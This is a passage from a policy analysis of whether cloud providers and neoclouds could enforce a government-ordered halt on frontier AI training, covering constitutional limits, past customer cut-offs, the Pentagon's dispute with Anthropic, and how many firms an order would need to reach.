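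Lu answers that encryption differs from a foreign language, which anyone can learn, because only people with the key can read encrypted data. More recent Supreme Court decisions protect the contents of mobile phones and records of where people carry them, which suggests that the Court now treats digital data as more sensitive than Kerr expected. But no court has settled the question for data in the cloud.

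The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and those acting for it, so a provider's reason for searching also matters. Courts have let technology companies search customers' files for images of child abuse when the companies had their own business reasons. In one case, Facebook only had to state that it had such a reason. A federal appeals court has distinguished a duty to report illegal images that a company finds from a duty to search for them.

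The 2024 proposal was legally safer because it covered training that a provider already knew about. A halt would require providers to search for forbidden runs, so courts would be much more likely to treat Oracle as an agent of the government and to require a warrant or another legal justification before Oracle opened OpenAI's files.

It is unclear whether the newer detection methods count as searches. A sensor on a power cable reads no files, but Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments show that it can reveal whether a chip is training a model. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police had conducted a search when they measured the heat coming from a house. A developer could argue that power readings are similarly revealing. The government would reply that the decision depended mainly on the special protection given to homes, and that industrial sites have much less protection.

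#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment also limits what the government can force a company to say. Courts generally allow laws that make businesses disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, as long as the burden is reasonable. Lu thinks a requirement to report how much compute a customer used and when would pass. A requirement to judge whether a model could help with malicious activity is less certain to pass, because the provider would have to give an opinion on a disputed question.

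Lu's strongest objection is to forcing a provider to build a way around its own encryption. Courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, so making Amazon write decryption software could count as forcing it to speak. A law that required Amazon, Microsoft or Google to read data inside their protected computing services would make them write new software and break promises to their customers.

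Supporters of customer checks reply that governments can learn a lot without going this far. Issues compares the checks to those at banks, which verify clients' identities without surveilling their finances. The Supreme Court upheld the main US bank-reporting law against constitutional challenges in 1974. The bank comparison is convincing for identities and chip-hours, but much weaker for the contents of a training job.

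These limits favour restricting the number of connected chips over banning training based on what a model could do. A chip restriction would not require searching a customer's data or judging a model's dangers, whereas a capability-based ban would require more intrusive checks. OpenAI could also consent to inspections in return for continuing its permitted work, which would remove most of the Fourth Amendment problem.

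## Would cloud providers cut off a frontier developer?

The argument's fourth premise is that the companies holding the chips will comply with a halt. No government is known to have ordered a cloud provider to stop a frontier developer's training run, so the evidence has to come from other cut-offs and from what the providers would gain or lose by complying. That evidence suggests that Amazon, Google and Microsoft would probably obey a clear and legally sound order, but would interpret an unclear or legally doubtful one as narrowly as they could.

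### Customers that providers have cut off

Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, in January 2021. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), Amazon said it had complained for weeks about posts that encouraged violence. On January 9, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, it told Parler it would suspend all services at the end of the next day, and Parler went offline on the night of January 10.

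Parler argued that its contract with Amazon gave it 30 days to fix any breach. But another clause let Amazon suspend a customer immediately for breaking its rules, and Parler didn't deny that some of the posts broke them. On January 21 the judge refused to make Amazon restore the service. By then Parler had only a bare-bones website that relied on a Russian-owned company, as Rosenblatt reported in *Parler loses early legal battle* (2021).

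Microsoft's suspension of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, lasted only days. The European Union sanctioned Nayara, which is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, on July 18, 2025. Microsoft then suspended its services to the refiner, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). By July 28 Nayara was complaining that it had lost access to its own data. S&P Global reports that the company, which has about 8% of India's refining capacity, blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions.

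Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to intervene. Microsoft restored the services two days after the court issued a notice, before the scheduled hearing (WorldECR, 2025). Microsoft said it was still discussing the matter with the EU (IANS, *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case*, 2025).

Microsoft moved more slowly against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review on August 15 and hired a law firm to conduct it. In late September, seven weeks after the article, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. It continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, and has not announced that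 it restored the services.

The review confirmed parts of the story without anyone at Microsoft opening the customer's files. Microsoft's vice chair, Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers used the company's own business records, including how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands. But he acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft couldn't access. The review also came too late to keep the data in place. Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

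Amazon and Microsoft clearly can cut off a customer at short notice, but whether they would do the same to OpenAI or Anthropic is much less clear. The three customers they acted against, Parler, Unit 8200 and Nayara, hadn't agreed to buy tens of billions of dollars of compute, and the providers hadn't invested in them. Amazon and Microsoft also acted on their own judgement. They were enforcing their terms of service against Parler and Unit 8200, and training a large model doesn't break those terms. With Nayara, Microsoft was interpreting sanctions, and no government is known to have told it to cut off the company.

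A halt also has to stop the customer from moving to another provider. Parler found another host, though a poor one, and Unit 8200 had weeks to leave Microsoft's cloud. A developer could copy a half-trained model to another cloud in far less time than Microsoft took to finish its review.

Nayara's case points to a further problem for training runs outside the United States. If Washington ordered Microsoft to stop a run in an Indian data center, the developer could ask an Indian court to order Microsoft to continue it. If the court agreed, Microsoft, which has assets and customers in both countries, would have to decide which order would be less damaging to disobey.

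### The Pentagon's ban on doing business with Anthropic

The closest thing to an order to cut off a frontier developer came in February 2026, in a dispute unrelated to halting training. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also announced that companies doing business with the US military could no longer conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) reproduces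 both announcements.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the US military. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban required them to stop renting compute to Anthropic immediately. Anthropic had not yet signed its contracts with SpaceX, so it would have lost most of the chips it used to train models and serve customers.

The formal designation, which Anthropic received on March 4, was far narrower. It excluded Anthropic from supplying products or services for the Pentagon's national security systems, either directly or as a subcontractor. It did not limit what other companies could sell to Anthropic.

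#### What the cloud companies did

All three companies followed the narrow version. Microsoft told CNN that its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded it could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Pentagon. Google said it understood it could still work with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). Amazon helped customers move their Pentagon work to other AI models on its cloud and kept offering Claude for everything else, as Lamba reported in *Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others* (2026). None announced a cut in the compute it rented to Anthropic.

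Microsoft also supported Anthropic in court. In a March 10 brief, Microsoft (2026) asked the judge to suspend the designation for existing contracts. It objected that the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but given its contractors no time. Contractors would have to check which of their products contained Claude, rebuild those products and perhaps renegotiate their contracts. Microsoft added that the government had never publicly taken such a step against an American company, and that Hegseth's threat to ban all dealings with Anthropic made any partnership with it riskier.

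Hegseth's wider ban stood until March 26, when Judge Rita Lin suspended it. Lin later wrote that any company doing business with both Anthropic and the Pentagon during the four weeks it was in force would have been violating it. That presumably includes all three cloud companies. After the suspension, they expanded their business with Anthropic. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a new agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for TPUs on April 6, and a further $5 billion investment from Amazon on April 20.

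Companies with less at stake in Anthropic were more cautious. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, even though the designation didn't cover that work. Lockheed Martin told Fortune (2026) that it expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on any single supplier of language models. A company that uses Claude can often replace it with another model, while a cloud company that has built data centers for Anthropic would have to find another tenant.

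#### What the courts decided

The government didn't defend the wider ban for long. Its lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid all commercial activity with Anthropic, though they had refused to agree to an injunction against the ban.

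On August 27 Lin ruled that the ban and the designation were unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had violated the company's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, because the statute concerns covert sabotage and Anthropic had openly disagreed about contract terms.

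A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, in a separate case about a designation under another statute. It ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse some national-security work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

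The September ruling concerned what the Pentagon buys and doesn't appear to revive the ban on selling compute to Anthropic. Under the two rulings, the government has wide discretion over its own suppliers, but it has no established power under these statutes to decide who else those suppliers sell to, and a halt would require that power.

Lin noted that the Pentagon could still enforce the ban without legal authority. It has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so it could quietly refuse future contracts to companies that kept dealing with Anthropic. A cloud company would find it hard to prove that this was why it had lost a contract.

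The case also suggests that a government should write a halt to cover every developer above a stated size, because such an order would be harder to attack as retaliation than one aimed at a company that had just criticised the president. Due process would be harder to satisfy. Lin faulted the government for acting without notice when it had shown no urgency, but advance notice of a halt would give developers time to copy their models elsewhere. The government would need evidence that the danger was urgent, or would have to impose a short freeze and hear objections during it.

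Within days, the cloud companies carried out the part of the order that had a plausible legal basis, but they ignored a part that the government later declined to defend. The episode therefore doesn't show that they would defy a halt, and a valid statute with penalties would leave them much less room to do so.

### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes its relationship with Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "multifaceted and complex". All three rent compute to Anthropic, have invested significantly in it, compete with it and use its models. These ties give them reasons to resist a halt and to enforce it unevenly.

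#### Reasons to resist

Cloud providers could bear the loss of rent, though it would be large. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, or about $22 billion a year. If two-thirds of that went to research and training, halting all such work would cost Anthropic's suppliers about $15 billion a year. Halting only large runs would cost them less. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a combined annual revenue of well over a trillion dollars, and they could rent some of the freed chips to other customers, because AI compute has been scarce. That would be harder if the halt also applied to the other developers most likely to want the chips.

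Future contracts matter more. Anthropic has committed to spend $542 billion to $567 billion on compute and infrastructure, under agreements that last up to 20 years. Suppliers are buying chips and building data centers to meet such commitments. A long halt could leave them with hardware that loses value as newer chips come out, and whether Anthropic still had to pay for it would depend on their contracts.

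Cloud providers that own shares in a developer could also lose money on those shares in a halt. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion just over a year later, and Fortune (2026) named Amazon and Google as two of the early investors with the most to gain when the company lists on the stock market. At that valuation, a 10% stake would be worth about $97 billion and would lose about $32 billion if a halt cut Anthropic's value by a third. That loss is about twice the yearly rent that all of Anthropic's suppliers together might lose.

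When Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud. Stopping Anthropic's training could therefore reduce both Microsoft's cloud revenue and the value of its investment.

A halt might hurt these investors less than one might expect from such figures. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion, about twice its compute bill. If every developer had to stop large training runs, Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, spend less on new ones and worry less about a competitor overtaking it, so its short-term profits might rise. But investors presumably value Anthropic at nearly a trillion dollars because they expect much better models, so they would probably still fight a halt that might last for years.

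Providers would have less reason to resist a halt that applied to all of them. A company that cuts off a customer on its own risks losing that customer to a competitor, as Microsoft apparently risked losing Unit 8200 to Amazon. If the order covered both Amazon and Google, Amazon wouldn't have to worry that Google would take over Anthropic's training.

#### Reasons to comply selectively

A provider might also welcome a halt that hurt its rivals more than itself. If Google had to decide which computing jobs counted as forbidden training, it could judge doubtful cases strictly for Anthropic and leniently for Google DeepMind. It wouldn't need to lie, because the line between training and inference is often unclear. The prospectus warns that Anthropic's suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". SpaceX, another supplier and competitor, can end its contract with Anthropic on 90 days'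 notice, according to PitchBook (2026).

A June 2026 episode shows how hard it can be to judge a supplier's motives. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of Anthropic's newest models, and that its warning led the White House to act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the weakness was narrow, but the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing Fable 5 and its underlying model, Mythos 5, to foreign nationals. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model.

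Amazon had a good reason to report a security flaw. Its competing AI business gave it another reason to do so, while its investment of billions of dollars in Anthropic gave it a reason not to. That investment didn't stop it from giving a warning that led to restrictions on Anthropic. But the government sent its order to Anthropic and not to a cloud company, so the episode is only weak evidence about whether Amazon would have switched off Anthropic's machines.

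Outside checks would be the best protection against selective enforcement. The government could have inspectors apply the same test to each provider's own AI lab as to its customers, and let developers appeal quickly to someone other than their provider. Without these checks, developers would have good reason to suspect any provider that cut them off, even one acting honestly.

### How governments can put pressure on large companies

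Large listed companies have a lot to lose by disobeying. Their data centers are worth many billions of dollars and can't move. They need export licences to install advanced chips in many countries, and data centers that break the November rule on Chinese customers already risk restrictions on future chips. Their executives must also tell investors about major legal risks, so secretly breaking a halt could mean misleading shareholders and auditors as well as the government.

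Government contracts add to the pressure. Microsoft describes itself in its brief as "a major U.S. government contractor" that provides the military with cloud computing and AI. Excluding Microsoft or Amazon from Pentagon work would cost them revenue and could worry other customers.

Such exposure can affect a provider's behaviour even when neither the provider nor its customer is European. Microsoft cut off Nayara, an Indian refiner that supplies a noticeable share of the country's fuel, because of EU sanctions. It restored the services so quickly that the cutoff may have gone further than the sanctions required. A company with a large business in Europe could reasonably prefer a dispute with one customer to a penalty from the EU.

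But the government also depends on the cloud providers. Hegseth allowed the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude, a single company's product. Moving military systems off Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud would presumably take far longer, so a threat to end those contracts immediately would not be very believable. Large companies can also afford long court cases, and Microsoft filed its brief within a week of the formal designation. The government therefore has the most leverage when the law is clear and it can impose a penalty, such as a fine or the refusal of a chip licence, without damaging its own work.

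### The conflict with competition policy

A halt is easier to enforce when few companies own most of the compute, but competition authorities broadly want the cloud market to be less concentrated. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers move to another provider and, from January 2027, bans charges for switching. In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority recommended considering special rules for Amazon and Microsoft because of their power in the cloud market.

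Critics can object that a halt enforced through hyperscalers would entrench them. Governments would come to depend on these companies and might hesitate to break them up or help their competitors. Monitoring rules would also cost a small provider more, relative to its revenue, than Amazon. And hyperscalers would learn more about the rival AI developers that rent chips from them.

Policies that spread cloud power among more companies would make a halt harder. The government would have to send orders to more owners, and there would be a greater chance that one refused or was beyond its reach. Easy switching between providers is good for ordinary customers, but it would also help a developer escape a halt.

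The best reply is that a halt depends on knowing who runs each large cluster, not on the same five companies owning them. A government could place the same duties on anyone operating more than, say, 50,000 connected H100s, whether Amazon or a new competitor. Smaller providers would be exempt. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, 50,000 H100s cost $1.5 billion, so a monitoring team costing $10 million a year would add less than 1% to that each year. Governments already enforce identity checks at thousands of banks.

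Rules on switching cloud providers could exempt jobs under a halt order, and if providers reported usage only to the government, they would learn less about their rivals. Some competition measures would even help. For example, if authorities made cloud companies sell their stakes in AI developers, they would have less to lose from enforcing a halt, though they would still lose rental income and might still run competing AI labs.

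Competition law is another reason to use a government order instead of a voluntary agreement among providers. Parler accused Amazon of cutting it off to help Twitter, in violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements. The claim made little progress because Parler had no evidence that Amazon and Twitter had agreed on anything, and Amazon didn't yet host Twitter's main service. An agreement by Amazon, Google and Microsoft to stop supplying Anthropic would be easy to prove, and all three compete with Anthropic. Their lawyers would probably advise them to wait for a government order.

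The political part of the objection is harder to answer. Even if the law treated every large cluster alike, officials planning a halt would find it easier to negotiate with five familiar companies than with fifty new ones. They might therefore oppose measures that would bring new companies into the market, even if competition authorities recommended them.

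## Do neoclouds weaken the enforcement point?

The argument's fifth premise is that too little compute lies outside a halt's coverage to sustain frontier training. Neoclouds cast doubt on this because they rent large clusters to the same developers that rent from Amazon and Microsoft. So far they have made a halt only slightly harder. At the end of 2025, halt orders to six companies would probably have reached 90% of the compute that frontier developers used. Today it would take orders to about eight. The contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2026 should raise the number of companies that a halt would need to cover to about a dozen by early 2028.

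### How a neocloud pays for its chips

A neocloud usually starts by signing a customer to a multi-year contract. It borrows against the expected payments to buy chips, which also serve as collateral. It then installs the chips, often in a building that another company owns, and repays the debt from the customer's payments. CoreWeave had raised $12.9 billion of asset-backed debt by the end of 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Its revenue that year was $1.9 billion.

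Lenders worry that a young AI developer may stop paying within five or ten years, so a richer company sometimes guarantees part of the debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such arrangement at Lake Mariner, a site in New York State. The bitcoin-mining company TeraWulf is developing the buildings, and its project companies borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% interest to pay for them. Fluidstack, a neocloud, rents each finished building for ten years and supplies the space to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the debt. Fluidstack has similar arrangements at four other sites, and the five together have $15.2 billion of debt and will have 1.43 gigawatts of capacity.

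The chips and the buildings have different owners. A company that exists only for this transaction is borrowing up to $34.5 billion to buy racks of Google's TPUs, which it leases to Anthropic. An order to the chips' owner would reach a financing vehicle that presumably has no engineers on site. Fluidstack, which Anthropic pays for operating services, would be a better target.

### The main firms and their contracts

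| Neocloud | Capacity | Sites | Large customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 850 MW at the end of 2025, or about 850,000 H100e | Mostly the United States, some in Europe | Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic |
| Fluidstack | 1.43 GW planned for Anthropic | Five US sites | Anthropic |
| Nscale | 831 MW, with about 25,000 chips running | Norway, Texas, West Virginia | Microsoft, Anthropic (reported) |
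| Lambda | About 350 MW planned at one Texas site | Texas, Missouri | Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic (reported) |
| TensorWave | More than 2 GW secured, mostly for future use | Several US sites | OpenAI |
| Nebius | Target of 0.8 to 1 GW by the end of 2026, set in late 2025 | Finland, New Jersey and elsewhere | Microsoft, Meta |

These capacities are not directly comparable because some are running and others are only planned. The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* puts Nscale at 831 megawatts but reports that only about 25,000 of its nearly 289,000 active or contracted chips are running. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, about what Abilene uses, 25,000 chips need about 50 megawatts, so most of Nscale's 831 megawatts must still be unused.

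Nscale's largest contract is for computing at its Monarch campus in West Virginia. Aker (2026), a Norwegian company that owns part of Nscale, announced in a regulatory notice that the contract was worth about $45 billion, but didn't name the customer. Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale's $45bn AI compute contract* reports that a source told Reuters the customer was Anthropic and the deal covers about 460 megawatts over six years. A source also confirmed the deal to the news agency AFP (eNCA's *Anthropic signs $35B computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* (2026)).

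The evidence for Anthropic's $35 billion deal with Lambda is weaker, because it comes entirely from unnamed sources. w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda* noted that none of the companies had commented publicly. The reported price is plausible, though, because it is close to that of the Nscale contract. Paying $35 billion for 350 megawatts over six years comes to about $17 million per megawatt per year, compared with $16 million for Nscale.

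In November 2026, TensorWave announced a six-year deal to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD chips at an undisclosed price (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*).

None of this capacity appears to be running yet. TensorWave expects to deliver its first chips in the first half of 2027 and the last by early 2028. Nscale's are due from the end of 2027 (Kobie, *Reports*, 2026). In October, Nscale and Anthropic were discussing a second contract of about the same size (Radar Digital, *Nscale and Anthropic negotiate new US$ 45 billion deal*, 2026).

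### Why neoclouds could make a halt harder

Each new firm has to understand the order, identify the affected jobs and stop them. Amazon and Microsoft have large legal and security departments and have cut off customers before. Nscale grew out of an Australian cryptocurrency miner and raised most of its money in under two years. There seems to be no published comparison of how well neoclouds and hyperscalers monitor their customers, but the younger firms are probably less prepared.

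A neocloud may also depend on the customer it is ordered to cut off. Under their contract, Anthropic would pay Nscale about $7.5 billion a year, more than CoreWeave's 2025 revenue. Amazon could survive losing Anthropic's payments, but Nscale might default on its loans, so it would have a much stronger reason to fight the order or interpret it narrowly.

A default could also let lenders seize the chips and sell them to a company that the halt doesn't cover. This risk is much smaller if Anthropic keeps renting the chips for inference, which the halt permits.

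The research firm Gartner describes "sovereign neoclouds" that promise to keep customers' data and operations within one country and protect them from foreign legal claims (Gibson (2026), in *Neocloud providers becoming a force in AI cloud market*). A contract can't override a law that applies to the provider. But the US has much less leverage over a European neocloud with no American offices or customers than over Microsoft, unless the neocloud needs more American chips.

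Gartner expects neoclouds to have 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, or about $53 billion a year. That may be too low, because the Nscale and Lambda contracts alone would bring in about $13 billion a year from one developer.

### Why they may be easier to control than they look

The three large contracts of 2026 are all for sites in the United States. Nscale is British, but its chips at Monarch will be in West Virginia, where American courts and inspectors can reach them. Neoclouds are building in more countries, but the clusters they have promised to OpenAI and Anthropic are not spread as widely.

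Neoclouds also have few large customers. CoreWeave got more than half of its 2024 revenue from one customer (Garfinkle, 2025, *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025's first big tech IPO*), and TensorWave's new capacity will serve only OpenAI. Such a provider doesn't need elaborate identity checks to find the customer, though it may still struggle to tell training from inference. A government could also ask the few frontier developers to list every company that supplies them with compute.

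#### Capacity that hyperscalers rent

Neoclouds rent a lot of their chips to hyperscalers. In 2025 Nscale and Aker signed a five-year contract worth about $6.2 billion to supply Microsoft (Aker, 2025). That November, Lambda agreed to host tens of thousands of chips for Microsoft (SiliconANGLE, 2025). If Microsoft rents these chips to a developer, an order to Microsoft would cover the chips without anyone having to contact the neocloud.

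That coverage can disappear when a contract changes. In March 2026, Nscale announced a letter of intent to supply Microsoft with up to 1.35 gigawatts at Monarch (Nscale, 2026). *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that Microsoft had withdrawn and that Anthropic had taken 460 megawatts there. An order to Microsoft would have covered the planned cluster in March, but by August covering it required an order to Nscale.

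#### Nvidia's support

Most neoclouds depend on Nvidia for more than chips. Tunguz reports that in November 2026 Nvidia had $102 billion of commitments to lease cloud and data-center capacity, including $32 billion directly with neoclouds. Nvidia sells chips to these companies and then promises to rent computing from them, which gives lenders more confidence that the companies can repay their debts.

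Lambda shows how far this support can go. According to Sacra, Nvidia agreed to rent back about 10,000 chips from Lambda for $1.3 billion over four years, and another 8,000 for $200 million. Nvidia also reportedly holds the lease on the Texas building where Lambda will install chips for Anthropic. The infrastructure company Hut 8 is developing that building, so the cluster involves at least four companies.

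If Nvidia refused to sell Lambda more chips or withdrew its financial support, Lambda would probably have trouble growing. The US government could use this dependence by making Nvidia's future sales and leases conditional on compliance with a halt. The threat would be weaker against a neocloud that already had all the chips it needed, and it wouldn't work on TensorWave, which uses only AMD hardware and whose investors include AMD's venture arm.

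Nvidia also has a commercial reason to keep neoclouds in business. Google and Amazon make chips that compete with Nvidia's, and Tunguz argues that a wider range of buyers is Nvidia's best defence against them.

### Whether financial strain will bring mergers

Neoclouds were growing quickly and running short of cash in late 2026. The research firm GlobalData found that revenue had more than doubled at CoreWeave and Nebius, but neoclouds were spending far more cash than they generated (Gibson 2026, *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure*). Their net debt had risen sharply since the start of the year. GlobalData expects companies without strong backers to merge or find a buyer, and thinks this will happen faster if Nscale and Lambda raise too little in their planned share offerings. In October, The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose*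 described similar worries among investors.

Some of the promised capacity may therefore never exist. Anthropic's amended prospectus lists $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that one side can end, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*. Only $4.3 billion of that is due by September 2027. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that even Microsoft has had to wait for some of the chips it rents from other companies.

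Mergers are likely, but they probably won't make a halt much easier. The firms most likely to disappear are small ones that could not host a frontier run anyway. If two of the larger neoclouds merged, a government would have one fewer order to send. Some recent purchases don't reduce the number of operators. Nscale, for example, agreed to buy a software company and the owner of the Monarch site, neither of which was a rival neocloud.

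Defaults could restore concentration more directly. If Fluidstack failed to pay its rent at Lake Mariner, Google, a hyperscaler, could take over the lease on the building where Anthropic's chips run. Google also supports Fluidstack's other four sites, though the terms vary. Hyperscalers could also buy half-finished sites cheaply, since they have more cash than most other bidders. But this would require a severe slump in demand for AI compute, and in May 2026 prices were still rising. It seems more likely that five or six well-funded neoclouds will survive.

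### How many firms an order must reach

By Epoch AI's estimates, the five frontier developers used about 6.13 million H100e in December 2025, so an order would have had to reach 5.51 million to cover 90% of their compute. The table assigns each developer's compute to its main owners, ignoring neoclouds for now.

| Firms that receive orders | Compute they add (H100e) | Running share |
|---|---|---|
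| Google and Amazon | 2,773,000 (used by Google DeepMind and Anthropic) | 45% |
| Meta | 996,000 (used by Meta) | 62% |
| SpaceX | 615,000 (used by SpaceXAI) | 72% |
| Microsoft and Oracle | Up to 1,743,000 (used by OpenAI) | Up to 100% |

These six firms would reach 90% as long as neoclouds supplied less than 613,000 H100e to the five developers. The developers would have needed to rent more than 70% of CoreWeave's fleet to exceed that limit from CoreWeave alone. An order to Microsoft would also reach any CoreWeave chips that Microsoft passed on to OpenAI. Six is therefore a fairly safe estimate for that date. Five might have been enough if Oracle's share of OpenAI's compute was small, but Epoch AI doesn't publish the split.

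The count for December 2026 is rougher. If the five developers' compute tripled during the year, as the world's did in 2025, they now use about 18 million H100e, and orders can miss only 10% of that, or 1.8 million. CoreWeave would have about 2.6 million if its fleet also tripled, and Converge Digest also lists it as a supplier to Anthropic. Fluidstack is beginning to house Anthropic's TPUs, which should exceed 1 million H100e once all have arrived. Together the two neoclouds could push the uncovered share above 10%, so a careful government would send them orders too, bringing the number of companies receiving orders to eight.

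Anthropic's published contracts cover too little of its spending to determine the number. Sean reports minimum commitments of $276 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, out of $895 billion. Even if none of the contracts overlap, the total rises to only about $602 billion, or two-thirds, after adding $80 billion for Nscale and Lambda, up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX, and the $125.2 billion that Forlini reports for data centers Anthropic will lease itself. The contracts also last for different periods, so their dollar values are a poor guide to how much compute each firm supplies in a given month.

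By early 2028 Nscale, Lambda and TensorWave should bring the count to eleven, or twelve if Nebius rents a large cluster directly to a frontier developer. Smaller suppliers might add a few more. Forkast lists a $10 billion commitment by Anthropic to a company called Volta. At Nscale's price, that would buy about 100 megawatts for six years, enough for roughly 125,000 H100e.

A government aiming for only 90% could leave out the three newest neoclouds. At Abilene's ratio of compute to power, their 1,267 megawatts would provide about 1.6 million H100e. If frontier developers' compute triples again in 2027, to about 55 million H100e, the three neoclouds' share would be 3%. Newer chips provide more compute per megawatt, but even doubling the neoclouds' compute would bring their share to only 6%.

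Leaving neoclouds out would still be a serious mistake, because the size of the largest uncovered cluster matters more than the percentage left uncovered. At the same ratio, Nscale's 460 megawatts would hold about 570,000 H100e, twice as much as the largest known site that orders to the hyperscalers and SpaceX would not cover today. In 100 days it could perform about 2×10²⁷ operations, almost four times as many as Grok 4's training run. Even if all of Anthropic's other suppliers obeyed the halt, Monarch alone would be large enough for a frontier run.

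## Do data centers controlled by AI developers weaken the enforcement point?

When a developer rents chips from a neocloud, a separate company owns them. But Google and Meta train mostly on their own chips, so a government couldn't use an independent provider to halt their training. The ownership figures don't show this difference, because a Google chip counts towards the hyperscalers' share whether DeepMind or Anthropic is using it.

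When an AI developer controls its own data centers, a halt is harder to verify but not much harder to order. The government would send the order to the developer instead of a cloud provider. It would lose a second company that could report on the training run or stop it. That loss is greatest at Google, Meta and SpaceX. Anthropic and OpenAI are also arranging data centers for their own use, but other companies will own and run most of them.

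### Google and Meta

In December 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI relied mainly on chips owned by their own companies. Together they used about 3.2 million of the 6.1 million H100 equivalents used by the five frontier developers, or 52%. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab accounted for about 2.6 million of that. Independent providers therefore supplied only about half of frontier compute, even though hyperscalers may have owned up to 90% of it.

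When OpenAI trains at Abilene, Oracle keeps its own records of which machines OpenAI rents and for how long. These records are good evidence because the two companies have opposite interests in the size of the bill. Google's records of DeepMind's usage are internal, and Google could alter them without any other company noticing. Google's records may also be legally harder to obtain. Courts give little Fourth Amendment protection to information that a customer has given to a provider, but Google hasn't given these records to anyone. The government would need a reporting law, a subpoena or Google's consent.

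If OpenAI ignored a halt, the government could turn to Oracle, which rents data center capacity to OpenAI. Google runs its own data centers, so if it ignored a halt, the government would have to cut off their electricity or send officials inside, which could also interrupt Google's other services.

A forbidden run might be hard to find among these companies' other work. DeepMind could presumably borrow compute from Google's cloud business, so inspectors would have to check all of Google's AI chips. Recommendation systems used about half of Meta's compute, according to outside estimates from mid-2025. Epoch AI points out that these systems are large transformers too, so inspectors might not be able to tell from power use alone whether a company is training one of them or a language model.

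A halt would still be easier to enforce at these companies in some ways. The government knows who they are and where their largest sites are, and one order to Google would cover the chips, the network and the AI lab. Oracle might honestly mistake a customer's training run for inference, but Google knows what its own jobs are, so the government could require its executives to certify that they had stopped training and prosecute them if they lied. Nvidia would also have partial evidence, such as how many chips it sold to Meta, and many of a developer's own employees would know about a large run.

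Meta is also coming to rely more on other companies' compute. It signed large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to use much more compute than it owns as these take effect. Meta also doesn't own all its buildings. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* that Meta has moved $279 billion of data-center leases off its balance sheet.

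### SpaceX's Colossus sites

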